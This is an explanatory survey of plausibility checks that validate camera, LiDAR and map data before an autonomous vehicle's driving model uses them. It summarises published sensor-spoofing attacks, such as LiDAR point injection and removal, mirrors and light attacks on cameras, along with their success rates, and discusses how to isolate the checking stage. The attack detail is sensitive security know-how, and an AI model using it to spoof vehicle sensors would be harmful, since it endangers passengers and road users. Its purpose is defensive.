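# Plausibility checks on camera, LiDAR and map data before they reach a driving model

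## What does it mean to check sensor data before the driving model sees them?

An autonomous vehicle uses measurements from its cameras, laser scanners and other sensors to decide when to steer and brake. If an attacker, a fault or an unusual scene makes those measurements false, the vehicle may brake for no reason or hit a real obstacle. Plausibility checks are one defence. They compare the data with physics, another sensor, earlier data or a stored map, and flag any inconsistencies. A pre-validation stage is an isolated component that runs these checks before the primary decision model, the model or chain of models that turns sensor data into driving decisions, relies on the data.

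Suppose a vehicle is driving through a town at 50 km/h. Its LiDAR, a laser scanner, shows a car 15 m ahead, but its camera shows an empty road. The vehicle will cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds. It must brake at once if the car is real, but if someone has faked the car with a laser, braking hard needlessly endangers the passengers and the driver behind. How far software can resolve the conflict depends on what each sensor measures.

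### What cameras, LiDAR and maps record

A camera is a passive sensor: it gathers light that is already there. Each pixel records the colour and brightness of the light from one direction, and nothing about how far that light has travelled. A car 1.8 m wide at 15 m therefore fills the same width of the image as a picture of a car 3.6 m wide at 30 m. Software can estimate distance from the apparent size of familiar things, or from two cameras side by side. For two cameras, Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, gives the formula

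z = f × b / d

where z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, b the spacing between the cameras, and d the disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the two images. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a spacing of 0.5 m, a point 15 m away shifts by about 23 pixels. Underestimating that shift by one pixel changes the distance to 15.7 m. At 60 m, the same error of one pixel changes it to 72 m.

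LiDAR is an active sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 15 m away arrives after 100 billionths of a second. The distance and the pulse's direction give a point in space, and the points from one scan form a point cloud. A point cloud contains shapes but no colours, so it cannot show whether a traffic light is red. Echoes become sparse at long range, as *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. Fog, rain, snow and dust scatter and weaken the beam, and glass is a difficult surface because LiDAR depends on reflection, according to *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025).

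Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need for Object Detection*, rate the two sensors roughly as follows:

| | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of distance | Moderate | Very high |
| Colour | Yes | No |
| Ability to classify objects | Very high | Moderate |
| Performance at night | Poor | Very good |
| Performance in heavy rain, fog or snow | Poor | Poor |
| Images or scans per second | 30–60 | 10–20 |

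Bad weather and scan time matter especially for a check that compares camera and LiDAR data. Bad weather degrades both sensors, so each is an unreliable check on the other just when errors are most likely. At ten scans a second, a LiDAR scan takes a tenth of a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m, so some disagreement between an image and a point cloud is normal.

Vehicles in service carry several of each sensor. Waymo (2024) announced a sixth-generation driverless taxi system with 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, whose fields of view overlap. Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation with this system. Radar uses radio waves and measures speed well, but its resolution is low.

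Unlike camera and LiDAR data, the map is made before the journey. A high-definition (HD) map holds lane boundaries and centrelines, road markings, signs, poles and the positions of traffic lights. The industry generally expects an accuracy of 10–20 cm, though Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update*, knew of no official international requirement. They describe a scheme that sorts map information by how fast it changes. Lanes and road geometry are in a permanent static layer. Broken-down vehicles are in a layer that changes over hours, illegally parked vehicles in one that changes over minutes, and moving vehicles and pedestrians in one that changes within seconds. *Safety4DM* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the update interval of the static layer at about a month.

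A static map can thus confirm that a lane exists 15 m ahead and that no wall stands in it, but it cannot confirm or rule out a car there. To use the map, the vehicle needs localization, an estimate of where it is on the map. Waymo's vehicles localize by matching the map with live sensor data, according to the trade publication Automotive Dive. The map is therefore not wholly independent of the sensors it might help to check.

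### From measurement to steering

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes a standard pipeline with three steps after sensing. Perception turns images and point clouds into objects with a class and a position. Planning locates the vehicle, predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Control turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each module relies on the output of the one before it. Perception can turn a false cluster of LiDAR points into "car, 15 m, stationary", which can then lead to a braking command. By then, the system may no longer be using the camera image that conflicted with those points.

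Most systems also use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before the software looks for objects, while late fusion matches objects that each sensor's own software has already found. Neither is a plausibility check, because fusion has to produce an answer even when its inputs conflict, whereas a check can simply record the conflict.

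End-to-end systems map sensor data directly to a trajectory or control signals, without first producing a complete list of objects. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) corrupted the camera images of two such systems in a driving simulator and left the LiDAR and other sensors untouched. Driving scores, which combine the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions, still fell by up to 99%, so the untouched sensors did not protect these systems. The end-to-end design also limits where a check can go, because many existing detectors of false data need bounding boxes or class scores that these systems do not provide.

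Companies disagree about how far to take this design. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that comparison. Waymo's own architecture fuses camera, LiDAR and radar in one learned encoder, but the encoder still outputs objects. In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo lists safety validation while the system is driving as one of the design's advantages.

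### The stage and its four verdicts

A pre-validation stage sits between the sensors and the driving model. It receives images, point clouds, the stored map and the calibration, which consists of the camera's optical parameters and the measured position and orientation of each sensor relative to the others. It passes the data on with a verdict on their plausibility. The aim is close to what *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls state integrity, which means that the system's representation of the current world should match the real world. An input check can only serve that aim by finding data that do not match, so data that pass may still be false.

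For the car at 15 m, the four possible verdicts have these effects:

- Pass: the point cloud and the image go on unchanged.
- Pass with a warning: both go on whole, with a note that the points 15 m ahead have no counterpart in the image.
- Withhold part of the data: the stage holds back the suspect points and forwards the rest of the scan.
- Reject: the stage discards the whole scan. The vehicle drives on its remaining sensors or, if too little remains, moves to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

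Withholding can be the most dangerous of the four because it hides the car if the car is real. Deleted points also leave a gap that a planner may treat as free road, so the stage has to mark the region as unknown. A warning avoids this danger, but it helps only if the decision model has an input for warnings and engineers have trained or programmed it to respond to them.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) use similar responses later in the pipeline in *Connected Dependability Cage*. They run several perception models side by side, and a voter drops the output of any model that deviates too far from the others. When a second monitor finds objects unlike those in the training data, the vehicle switches to simpler, rule-based perception, and it can fall back on an emergency stop. They tested their monitors on real vehicles, but the voter compares lists of objects after perception, so the tests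 do not show how well the same responses would work on raw images and points.

### Impossible, improbable or in conflict

Two solid objects cannot occupy the same place, so if the data place a car inside a lorry, there is an error, however unusual the conditions. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) cites overlapping object shapes as an example of a check against a physical model. The check needs a tolerance because software estimates the outline of each object with some error, and two cars parked bumper to bumper may have outlines that overlap by a few centimetres. It also can't be applied to LiDAR points until software has assigned them to solid objects, because each point gives only a distance in a direction.

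A car parked on a motorway is improbable but possible, since vehicles do break down there, and the static map can neither confirm nor rule it out. Improbability alone justifies at most a warning, because a stage that withheld improbable data would remove the rare scenes in which the decision model most needs sensor data.

In the opening case, each measurement is possible and likely enough on its own, but the two conflict. The LiDAR points may come from an injected car or a patch of fog. The camera may have frozen, or glare may have washed the car out of the image. A knock to the sensor mount may have spoiled the calibration, so that the software compares the LiDAR points with the wrong part of the image. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. Aslam and colleagues note that a redundant perception path improves fault tolerance, but the system still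 has to determine which path is right. Both sensors may even be working perfectly. In an example from the same paper, a billboard with a picture of a car produces a camera image of a car and a LiDAR return from a flat panel.

When two sensors disagree, additional sensors can show which one is wrong. Zhang's method compares two estimates of depth, which takes at least three sensors, such as one LiDAR and two cameras. With those three, it can detect an attack on one sensor but can't identify which one. In a system with one LiDAR and n cameras, the method can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors, so it needs three cameras to identify one.

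Geissler and colleagues offer a way to keep doubt about an object apart from doubt about the sensor. They studied roadside sensors that watch traffic, in simulation, and checked objects that the sensors' software had already tracked. For each object they divide belief among three propositions: it exists, it does not exist, or its existence is unknown. The calculation reduces to two numbers between 0 and 1. Call a the sensor's fitness to judge, which falls if the sensor is unreliable or if the object lies outside its field of view or behind something else. Call b the fit between the reported object and what the checks expect of a real one. Then

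belief that it exists = a × b
belief that it does not exist = a × (1 − b)
unknown = 1 − a

An object that fits badly might have b = 0.2. If the sensor has a clear view and a = 0.9, the beliefs are 0.18 for existence, 0.72 against and 0.10 unknown. If a lorry blocks most of the view and a = 0.3, they become 0.06, 0.24 and 0.70. Although b is the same in both cases, the first result might support withholding the object's data, while the second supports only a warning.

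### The names this work goes by

Research on these checks appears under at least four names, not all of which refer to the same point in the pipeline. "Input sandboxing" is not an established term for any of this work. In computing, a sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted programs, so the term suggests the isolation of the stage more than the checks inside it.

"Plausibility checking" usually means testing a result against prior knowledge or another source, often after an object detector has run. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) takes a neural network's estimate of a vehicle, computes the radar signature such a vehicle should produce, and compares it with the measured points. On 1,192 real radar frames, correcting the poor matches improved the estimated heading by about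 19%. This method checks the network's estimate against the radar data, so if an attacker had falsified the radar points, an estimate that matched them would still pass.

Zhang's term "sensor data validation" comes closest to a pre-validation stage, since the method compares depth from the sensors before any object detection. Aslam and colleagues use "runtime monitoring", which covers any supervision of a system while it operates, including its final outputs. "Spoofing detection" is narrower and targets false signals fed to a sensor. The boundaries between these terms are loose, however, and the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) describes an independent system for detecting spoofed data that also flags obstructed and damaged sensors.

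### Measuring whether a check works

The detection rate is the share of attacked or faulty inputs that a check flags; some papers call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of correct inputs that it flags. The following counts are invented for illustration:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked scans | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Correct scans | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 190 / 200, or 95%, and the false alarm rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. Despite the low false alarm rate, 100 of the 290 flags, about a third, are false alarms. A check usually computes a residual, the difference between what a sensor reported and what another source predicts, and raises a flag when the residual exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold tends to catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the matching false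 alarm rate, since a check that flags everything detects every attack. Zhang first sets the threshold to give a chosen false alarm rate on attack-free data, then measures the detection rate.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) tested a monitor that compared real LiDAR data with deliberately shifted object positions. The monitor detected larger shifts more often, but its detection rate levelled off at around 90% because other things partly or fully hid some of the objects from the LiDAR.

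The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves a stated goal, so it depends on which goal is stated. Zhang inserted a false object 2.5 m wide into 1,000 recorded point clouds, 6 to 10 m ahead of the vehicle, and a LiDAR-only object detector detected it as an obstacle in 986 of them. This 98.6% success rate applies to an undefended detector and does not measure how often a complete vehicle would have braked. In the invented example, suppose that the vehicle brakes for the false car in 160 of the 200 attacked scans without the checking stage, and in 8 with it. The success rate falls from 80% to 4%, provided that a flag never causes braking itself. If the vehicle makes an emergency stop for each of the 190 flags, an attacker who only wanted it to stop succeeds in 198 of the 200 scans.

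## What false data can reach a vehicle's cameras and LiDAR?

An attacker at the roadside can make a false car appear 15 m ahead of a vehicle without access to its software. Feeding a sensor a false signal in this way is called spoofing. An injection attack adds LiDAR points or image content for an object that is not there, and a removal attack makes the data of a real object disappear. Researchers have carried out both with real equipment, but many of their tests stop at the sensor's output or at an object detector, and few check whether the false data affects braking.

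### Points for objects that are not there

A LiDAR measures distance by timing echoes, so a pulse from another laser can pass for an echo if it arrives at the right moment. An error of one billionth of a second moves the false point by 15 cm. The simplest method is to record the LiDAR's own pulses and send them back late. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which relayed pulses produced two ghost walls. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that relaying can't create an object closer than the attacker. To create a closer object, the attacker has to predict where the LiDAR will fire next.

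Early equipment could add only a few false points to a LiDAR scan. When Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, replayed such points to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, Apollo detected no obstacle. A real car about 7 m away covered a much wider angle and returned many more points. Attackers therefore had to exploit weaknesses in the detector. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, imitated distant or partly hidden cars, which return few points even when they are real, but tried to make the false car appear 5–8 m ahead. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, write that both attacks could add up to 200 points.

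Later attack equipment injected far more false points. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a laser system called PLA-LiDAR injected up to 4,200 points and produced false detections 51–98% of the time on two early detectors. The system replayed recordings of real objects, so the attacker no longer needed to know the detector's weaknesses. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of light to inject over 16,000 points into a Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR common in this research. A laser had injected fewer than 3,000 points into the same model at the same rotation speed.

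Newer LiDARs make injection harder. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when to send a fake echo. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists this feature for five of the six newer models it compares and none of the three first-generation ones. Other newer models use pulse fingerprinting, which marks the LiDAR's own pulses so that it can reject echoes without the mark. However, a study of nine commercial LiDARs found weaknesses in both generations, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

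### Real objects that disappear

The removal attack by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploits two ordinary features of LiDAR processing. The sensor usually keeps only the strongest echo in each direction, and a filter discards points very close to the sensor. A strong false echo inside that minimum distance replaces the real echo, and the filter then deletes the false one too. If the filter runs in the vehicle's software, a check could still find the suspicious points near the sensor, but only if it runs before the filter, because afterward the data contain only a gap.

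On a VLP-16, the attack covered a horizontal angle of 45°. At distance d, an attack angle θ hides a width of

w = 2d × sin(θ / 2)

At a distance of 10 m, removing LiDAR points across a 45° angle hides an area about 7.7 m wide, roughly two traffic lanes. With the target vehicle moving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points 92.7% of the time. It also reduced the detection rates of three models that fuse camera and LiDAR data by between 43% and 76%, even though it affected only the LiDAR. Collisions with a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle happened only in a driving simulator, under ideal conditions for the attacker.

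Sato and colleagues tested the removal of LiDAR points on a moving vehicle, using equipment that tracked it as it approached at 60 km/h from 110 m away. One version of the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 m away, which they give as its braking distance. The vehicle takes about 5.4 seconds to cover those 90 m. A second version, designed to overcome pulse fingerprinting, succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 m away. On three commercial LiDARs, this version removed over 96% of the points within an area 20° wide and 16° high. The team also injected at least 1,000 points at 60 km/h, but this injection method works only on older LiDARs with a predictable scan.

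They then attacked a vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized mock car and crashed into it. According to the project page, the vehicle carried a first-generation LiDAR, and the removal test ran at 5 km/h to avoid damage. The tests at 60 km/h measured the attack's effect on the LiDAR data and object detection.

### Mirrors

A mirror can add objects to LiDAR data or remove them without any electronics. If the mirror deflects a pulse and no echo returns, the object behind the mirror disappears from the data. If the deflected pulse hits another object and returns by the same path, the LiDAR places that object in the direction of the mirror, at the total distance from the sensor to the mirror to the object. With a mirror 5 m from the sensor and a wall 10 m from the mirror, false points appear 15 m from the sensor, behind the mirror.

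Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors outdoors to hide a real object from LiDAR and to create a false one. A mirror in front of a stationary vehicle removed a 50 cm traffic cone from the point cloud at every angle they tried. To create a false car, they placed mirror tiles at the corner of a junction. Autoware's detector reported a car with about 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six. The vehicle, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped for the false car, but in one arrangement it stopped only when it had nearly completed the turn.

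In a simulation, a vehicle braked from over 25 km/h for a false obstacle, and the car behind ran into it. Random timing and pulse fingerprinting don't protect against mirrors because the echoes come from the LiDAR's own pulses. A camera may help, since the false object exists only in the point cloud.

### How newer detectors respond

Most of these attacks targeted early object detectors. The ATLAS benchmark tests nine detectors, most of them newer, against simulated attacks. It contains over 460,000 point clouds, based on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset. That total includes twelve versions of the same drives, six with injection and six with removal, so there are far fewer distinct scenes.

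To simulate injection, the benchmark copies the LiDAR points of a real car into another scene, 15–20 m ahead of the vehicle. It discards false points that would lie behind a real surface and deletes most of the real points that the false car would hide. The attack budgets are 100–200, 300–500 and 500–1,000 points. The false car either keeps its position relative to the moving vehicle or stays fixed on the road. To simulate removal, the benchmark deletes 90–100% of the points in a sector 10–60° wide around a real vehicle, using removal rates that Sato and colleagues measured. Each attack period lasts 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds.

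An injection succeeds if the detector reports a box that overlaps the false car's box by at least 70% (shared volume divided by combined volume). A removal succeeds if no reported box overlaps the real vehicle's box by that much. The table gives success rates for the largest injection budget and for two removal widths. Accuracy is the detector's score on unaltered data.

| Detector | Input | Accuracy | Injection, moving with vehicle | Injection, fixed on road | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
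|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 10% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| CenterFormer | 1 scan | 69.9 | 20% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 28% | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| PHiM | 1 scan, in parts | 68.7 | 23% | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| LoGoNet | LiDAR and camera | 68.6 | 12% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 29% | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 35% | 46% | 100% | 53% |
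| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 39% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 35% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The 20° attack deletes every point in its sector and hides the target almost every time. The 60° attack leaves about a tenth of the points, which is often enough for the better detectors to find the car. With the smallest injection budget, success rates were lower, between 7% and 23%. These figures may understate the danger of injection, since a false car with a badly fitting box counts as a failed attack even though a planner might still brake for it. Discarding uncertain detections would not solve the problem, because for most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the detected false cars had confidence scores above 0.7.

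The results for LoGoNet, which uses both camera images and LiDAR, are the most relevant to a camera–LiDAR check. The attacks changed only the point clouds, so the images contained no false car. LoGoNet resisted the attack well when the false car moved with the vehicle. When the false car stayed in one place on the road, the attack succeeded 37% of the time, more often than against the LiDAR-only CenterPoint. Having an accurate image therefore did not ensure that the model would reject the false points.

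Across the nine detectors, those that better resisted removal tended to be more vulnerable to injection. Zhang, Panse and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that detectors using several scans carry false data forward in memory. Memory has some effect, but the latest scan matters most. In one removal test on CenterPoint-4f, the attack succeeded about 47% of the time when only the latest scan was false and 90% when all four were. When the latest scan was clean but the other three were false, the rate fell to about 15%.

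The second explanation is that training teaches the detector to accept inserted cars, like those in an injection attack. To give the detector more examples, developers often copy the points of cars from one training scene and paste them into others, sometimes where a real LiDAR could not have recorded them. To distinguish between the two explanations, the team gave PHiM a memory module that compares each scan with a prediction based on earlier data before detection starts. Removal attacks became slightly less successful at every width, but injection attacks became more successful in five of six settings. The team concluded that training was the more likely cause. This evidence is indirect, however, because the team changed the memory and left the pasted training examples in place.

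### False and damaged images

Attackers can change a camera image by altering the scene or by shining light into the lens. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an experiment in which a vehicle interpreted projected traffic signs as real ones. Attackers can also project images only in short bursts, which helps them evade anomaly detection software. Printed patches can hide objects from a detector or change their apparent class, and some patterns cause errors in the depth estimates of stereo cameras.

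Strong light can remove information from a camera image. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test in which a laser beneath a stop sign shone into a camera. The detector missed the sign and classified a building as a train. It found the sign again when the camera used high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which preserves detail in very bright and very dark areas.

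Many cameras create HDR images by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and combining them, which assumes that the lighting stays the same. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated that assumption with pulsed light, which affects some exposures more than others. The results varied widely across the eight cameras they tested. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro became extremely dark, as did about a third of those from a security camera. The attack works best at short range and in dim surroundings, and it does not target cameras that capture the full range of brightness in a single shot.

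The team also tested a stationary device running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became severely dark, and the display stopped showing the planned path. The device was not driving a vehicle, so the test does not establish how one would have behaved. The team also tried a defence that discards the inconsistent exposure before the camera combines the exposures into one image. In a controlled night-time test, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. Such a check has to run inside the camera's image processing, since later stages that receive only the finished image don't have the separate exposures.

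Some attacks require touching the sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack in which researchers in Munich place tape over a camera or LiDAR. If the tape shifts the sensor's whole view, the data would look much like a calibration error, because the camera and LiDAR would disagree across the scene instead of at a single object.

### When false data change how the vehicle drives

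False data have to survive sensor fusion, tracking and planning before they affect the brakes or steering. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and mapped the conditions under which each type of attack could do so. Some of their results are:

| False data | Possible driving action | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera patch creates an object | Braking | Detection relies on the camera alone |
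| Camera patch hides an object | Collision | Detection relies on the camera alone, and the effect lasts |
| Patch makes the camera misread a sign | Traffic violation | The sign matters in that scene, and no map data correct the error |
| Patch creates a false lane | Leaving the road | The effect lasts |
| LiDAR injection | Braking | LiDAR outweighs the other sensors, and the object is close |
| LiDAR removal | Collision | LiDAR outweighs the other sensors, and the effect lasts |

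These conditions are expert judgements based on published work, not measurements from one common test. The review also covers attacks on localization and delayed sensor data, but excludes end-to-end driving models.

The largest gap in the evidence is testing under sensor fusion, which was done for only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization. An attack on one sensor may fail if another still detects the real scene, though an attacker can also try to deceive both at once.

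A false object must usually be close to cause hard braking, but close objects need dense, accurate LiDAR points. According to the review, false objects less than 5 m away are difficult to create when the vehicle has a modern LiDAR and a robust detector. A more distant false object may still cause braking if it appears to be moving into the vehicle's path, because prediction software projects that movement forward.

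The effect of false data also depends on the driving software. Baidu Apollo smooths the paths of detected objects and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving, so some published attacks on prediction would fail against it. Tracking can also make a small error worse. In a test on recorded data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the prediction of its path disappeared.

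### Similar data without an attacker

Windows, wet roads and glossy bodywork can reflect LiDAR pulses in the same way as an attacker's mirror. A shop window can make a copy of a parked car appear behind the glass, while a wet road may deflect pulses away from the sensor and leave a gap in the point cloud. The points behind the window come from real echoes but are in the wrong place, so checking only signal strength or timing may not identify them as false.

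Rain, fog and snow add stray echoes and weaken real ones, so the data may resemble both injection and removal. Such weather also makes LiDAR attacks less effective, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out, so a harmless explanation is more plausible in a downpour. Dirt on the sensor is easier to recognise if it blocks the same directions in scan after scan. A gap that follows one car across the scene is harder to explain as dirt.

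Low sun or oncoming headlights can wash out part of a camera image much as a laser does. Ordinary LED lights can disturb HDR images because they flicker, so one exposure may record the light as on and another as off. Moving objects can leave ghost images because they change position between exposures. A check that flagged every inconsistency between exposures would therefore also flag some normal street scenes.

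Hardware faults can reduce or stop the sensor data. LiDARs monitor their own condition, including temperature and motor speed. According to Jin and colleagues, manufacturers' patents describe two levels of fault. After a minor fault, the LiDAR issues a warning and may continue with reduced performance, while a severe fault can make it shut down. The researchers' interference attack triggered these responses by disturbing the internal monitoring sensors, so a fault report from the LiDAR does not rule out an attack. After a forced shutdown, the LiDAR needed a manual restart.

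## Where does the checking stage sit, and what does isolating it achieve?

A check on the false car at 15 m can run before the driving model receives the data, alongside the model, or after perception has turned the points into an object. Its position determines which data it can examine and what happens to the vehicle if the check fails. Isolation protects the check from faults and intruders elsewhere in the vehicle, but it does not stop a false signal that reaches the sensor as light.

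### Gate, parallel monitor or later checker

A gate sits before the driving model, and no data reaches the model until the gate releases it. A parallel monitor receives a copy of the data while the driving model processes the original, and it can override the model's action, usually by braking. A checker placed after perception receives lists of objects instead of camera images and LiDAR points.

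| Placement | Checker is slow | Checker crashes | Checker is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in series | Every driving decision is late | The model receives no data or unchecked data, depending on the design | It withholds a real car or releases a false one |
| Parallel monitor | The vehicle may act before the veto arrives | The vehicle drives on without protection unless another component detects the crash | It brakes for nothing or permits a dangerous action |
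| Checker after perception | The planner uses old or unchecked objects | The planner receives no objects or unchecked ones | It deletes a real object or keeps a false one |

A gate has the most control over the data, but its delay adds directly to the vehicle's reaction time. If the brakes can slow the vehicle by 7.5 m/s every second, stopping from 50 km/h takes 12.9 m. With a real car 15 m ahead, all the sensing and computing has to finish within about 0.15 seconds, the time the vehicle takes to cover the remaining 2.1 m. Engineers also have to decide whether a crashed gate blocks all data or lets it all through. Blocking means one software bug can cut off the vehicle's sensor data, while letting everything through means an attacker can disable the protection by crashing the gate.

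Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, proposes a gate for the safety messages that vehicles send each other by radio. The gate must accept, drop, quarantine or escalate each message within 10 milliseconds. It escalates uncertain cases to a roadside computer, because dropping a genuine emergency-braking alert could cause a crash. A gate for camera and LiDAR data would have no such outside computer to check uncertain cases. Medam reports no tests of the design.

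A parallel monitor adds no delay, but its veto works better against removal attacks than injection attacks. If the driving model has missed a car, the monitor can brake. If the model is braking for a car that the monitor classifies as false, cancelling the braking is dangerous because the monitor may be wrong. A veto also leaves the false points in the memory of any model that combines several scans. The monitor counts as a pre-validation stage only if the vehicle waits for its result before acting on the data.

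A checker after perception can find the perception software's own mistakes, which no input check can. But a filter may already have deleted the points near the sensor that reveal a removal attack, and an end-to-end model may not output a list of objects to check. A vehicle can combine placements, for example by running very fast checks in a gate and slower ones in parallel.

### Packets, measurements and objects

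Sensors usually send data over the vehicle's network in packets, which can carry a sequence number and a timestamp. The fastest checks test whether the packets are complete, in order and recent. A camera that takes 30 images a second should produce a new timestamp every 33 milliseconds. If an image is 200 milliseconds old, a vehicle at 50 km/h has moved 2.8 m since the camera took it. Packet checks can find lost data, a stalled sensor or an intruder on the network who replays old packets with their original timestamps. They can't find false echoes from a laser, because the LiDAR puts those into valid packets with correct times.

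Checks on raw measurements use the pixels and points without grouping them into objects. Two identical consecutive images suggest a frozen camera, since a working one always adds a little noise. Other signs of trouble include a patch of the image at maximum brightness, a sector of the point cloud without echoes, and a dense cluster of points right in front of the sensor.

An object-level check needs a detector to find, for example, that the LiDAR data contain a car 15 m ahead and the image does not. The driving model may have a detector, but that detector's output comes too late for a stage placed before the model. Using it would also make the check depend on the component it is supposed to protect. The stage therefore needs its own detector, which should be fast, and simple enough for engineers to analyse.

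Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, use a LiDAR detector of this kind called Depth Clustering, which contains no neural network. It works upwards through each vertical column of a scan, starting from the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road. For each pair of neighbouring points it calculates the slope

α = arctan(Δz / Δx)

where Δz is the difference in height and Δx the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is near 0° on a flat road and near 90° on the back of a car. If it changes by more than a threshold, 10° in their tests, the algorithm marks that point and all those above it as part of an obstacle. It then groups the obstacle points. The result doesn't distinguish a car from a skip, but Bansal and colleagues argue that avoiding a collision only requires knowing which space is occupied.

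Finding a car in a camera image usually takes a neural network, which is much harder to verify than conventional code. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a protected safety monitor for a small rover and gave it only LiDAR data, partly because LiDAR processing doesn't necessarily need a learned component. A stage that compares objects in both sensors also has to process camera images, so it usually can't avoid using a neural network.

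### Isolating the checks step by step

Driving models run on large software libraries and full operating systems, which give intruders many ways in. If the checks shared memory with that software, an intruder who broke into it could change a verdict from "reject" to "pass".

Isolation starts by giving the checks memory that no other program can write to and a guaranteed share of the processor. This prevents a bug or an intruder in another program from corrupting the checks or taking their computing time. A busy program can slow another even when they run on separate processor cores, because the cores may share a cache and a connection to main memory. The system that Nesti and colleagues used can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth.

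A type-1 hypervisor makes the separation stronger. This small program runs directly on the hardware and divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. If an intruder takes over the driving model's operating system, the hypervisor still blocks access to the checks. On the rover, one virtual machine ran the neural network, the camera and the internet connection, while the other ran the LiDAR processing, the safety monitor and the motors. Each had its own processor cores, memory and ports.

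A separate chip also protects the checks against a flaw in the hypervisor or a failure of the main chip, but it needs more space and power. Two chips may still fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one of several works to warn of this, lists software, communication, calibration and power as things that redundant components may share.

With one-way data flow, the checks take in sensor data and send out verdicts, but the driving model's computer can't write anything back, so an intruder there can't use it to reach the checks. The rover had one buffer for each direction, and the hypervisor let only one side write to each. The rover's monitor had to read the neural network's commands, so an intruder could still send it false values. A pre-validation stage needs nothing from the driving model, so it can block all messages from it. The rover's buffers added a negligible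 delay in tests with 64-byte messages, but a pre-validation stage has to pass on whole images and point clouds.

The parser, the code that reads incoming packets, needs a restricted process of its own. A malformed packet may exploit a bug in the parser, such as a missing length check, and let the sender run code on the computer. That process should have no access to thresholds, verdicts or other files, and should pass on only arrays of a fixed format. An attacker who takes over the parser can then falsify the data it passes on, but can't alter the checks.

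Calibration and thresholds need protection because changing them can disable a check without touching its code. If an attacker rotates the camera's stored direction by 1°, a point 15 m away appears 26 cm out of place. Raising the threshold would hide real conflicts. The stage can keep these values in read-only memory and verify their digital signature at startup. The signature shows that nobody has altered the file, but not that the sensor has stayed in place since calibration.

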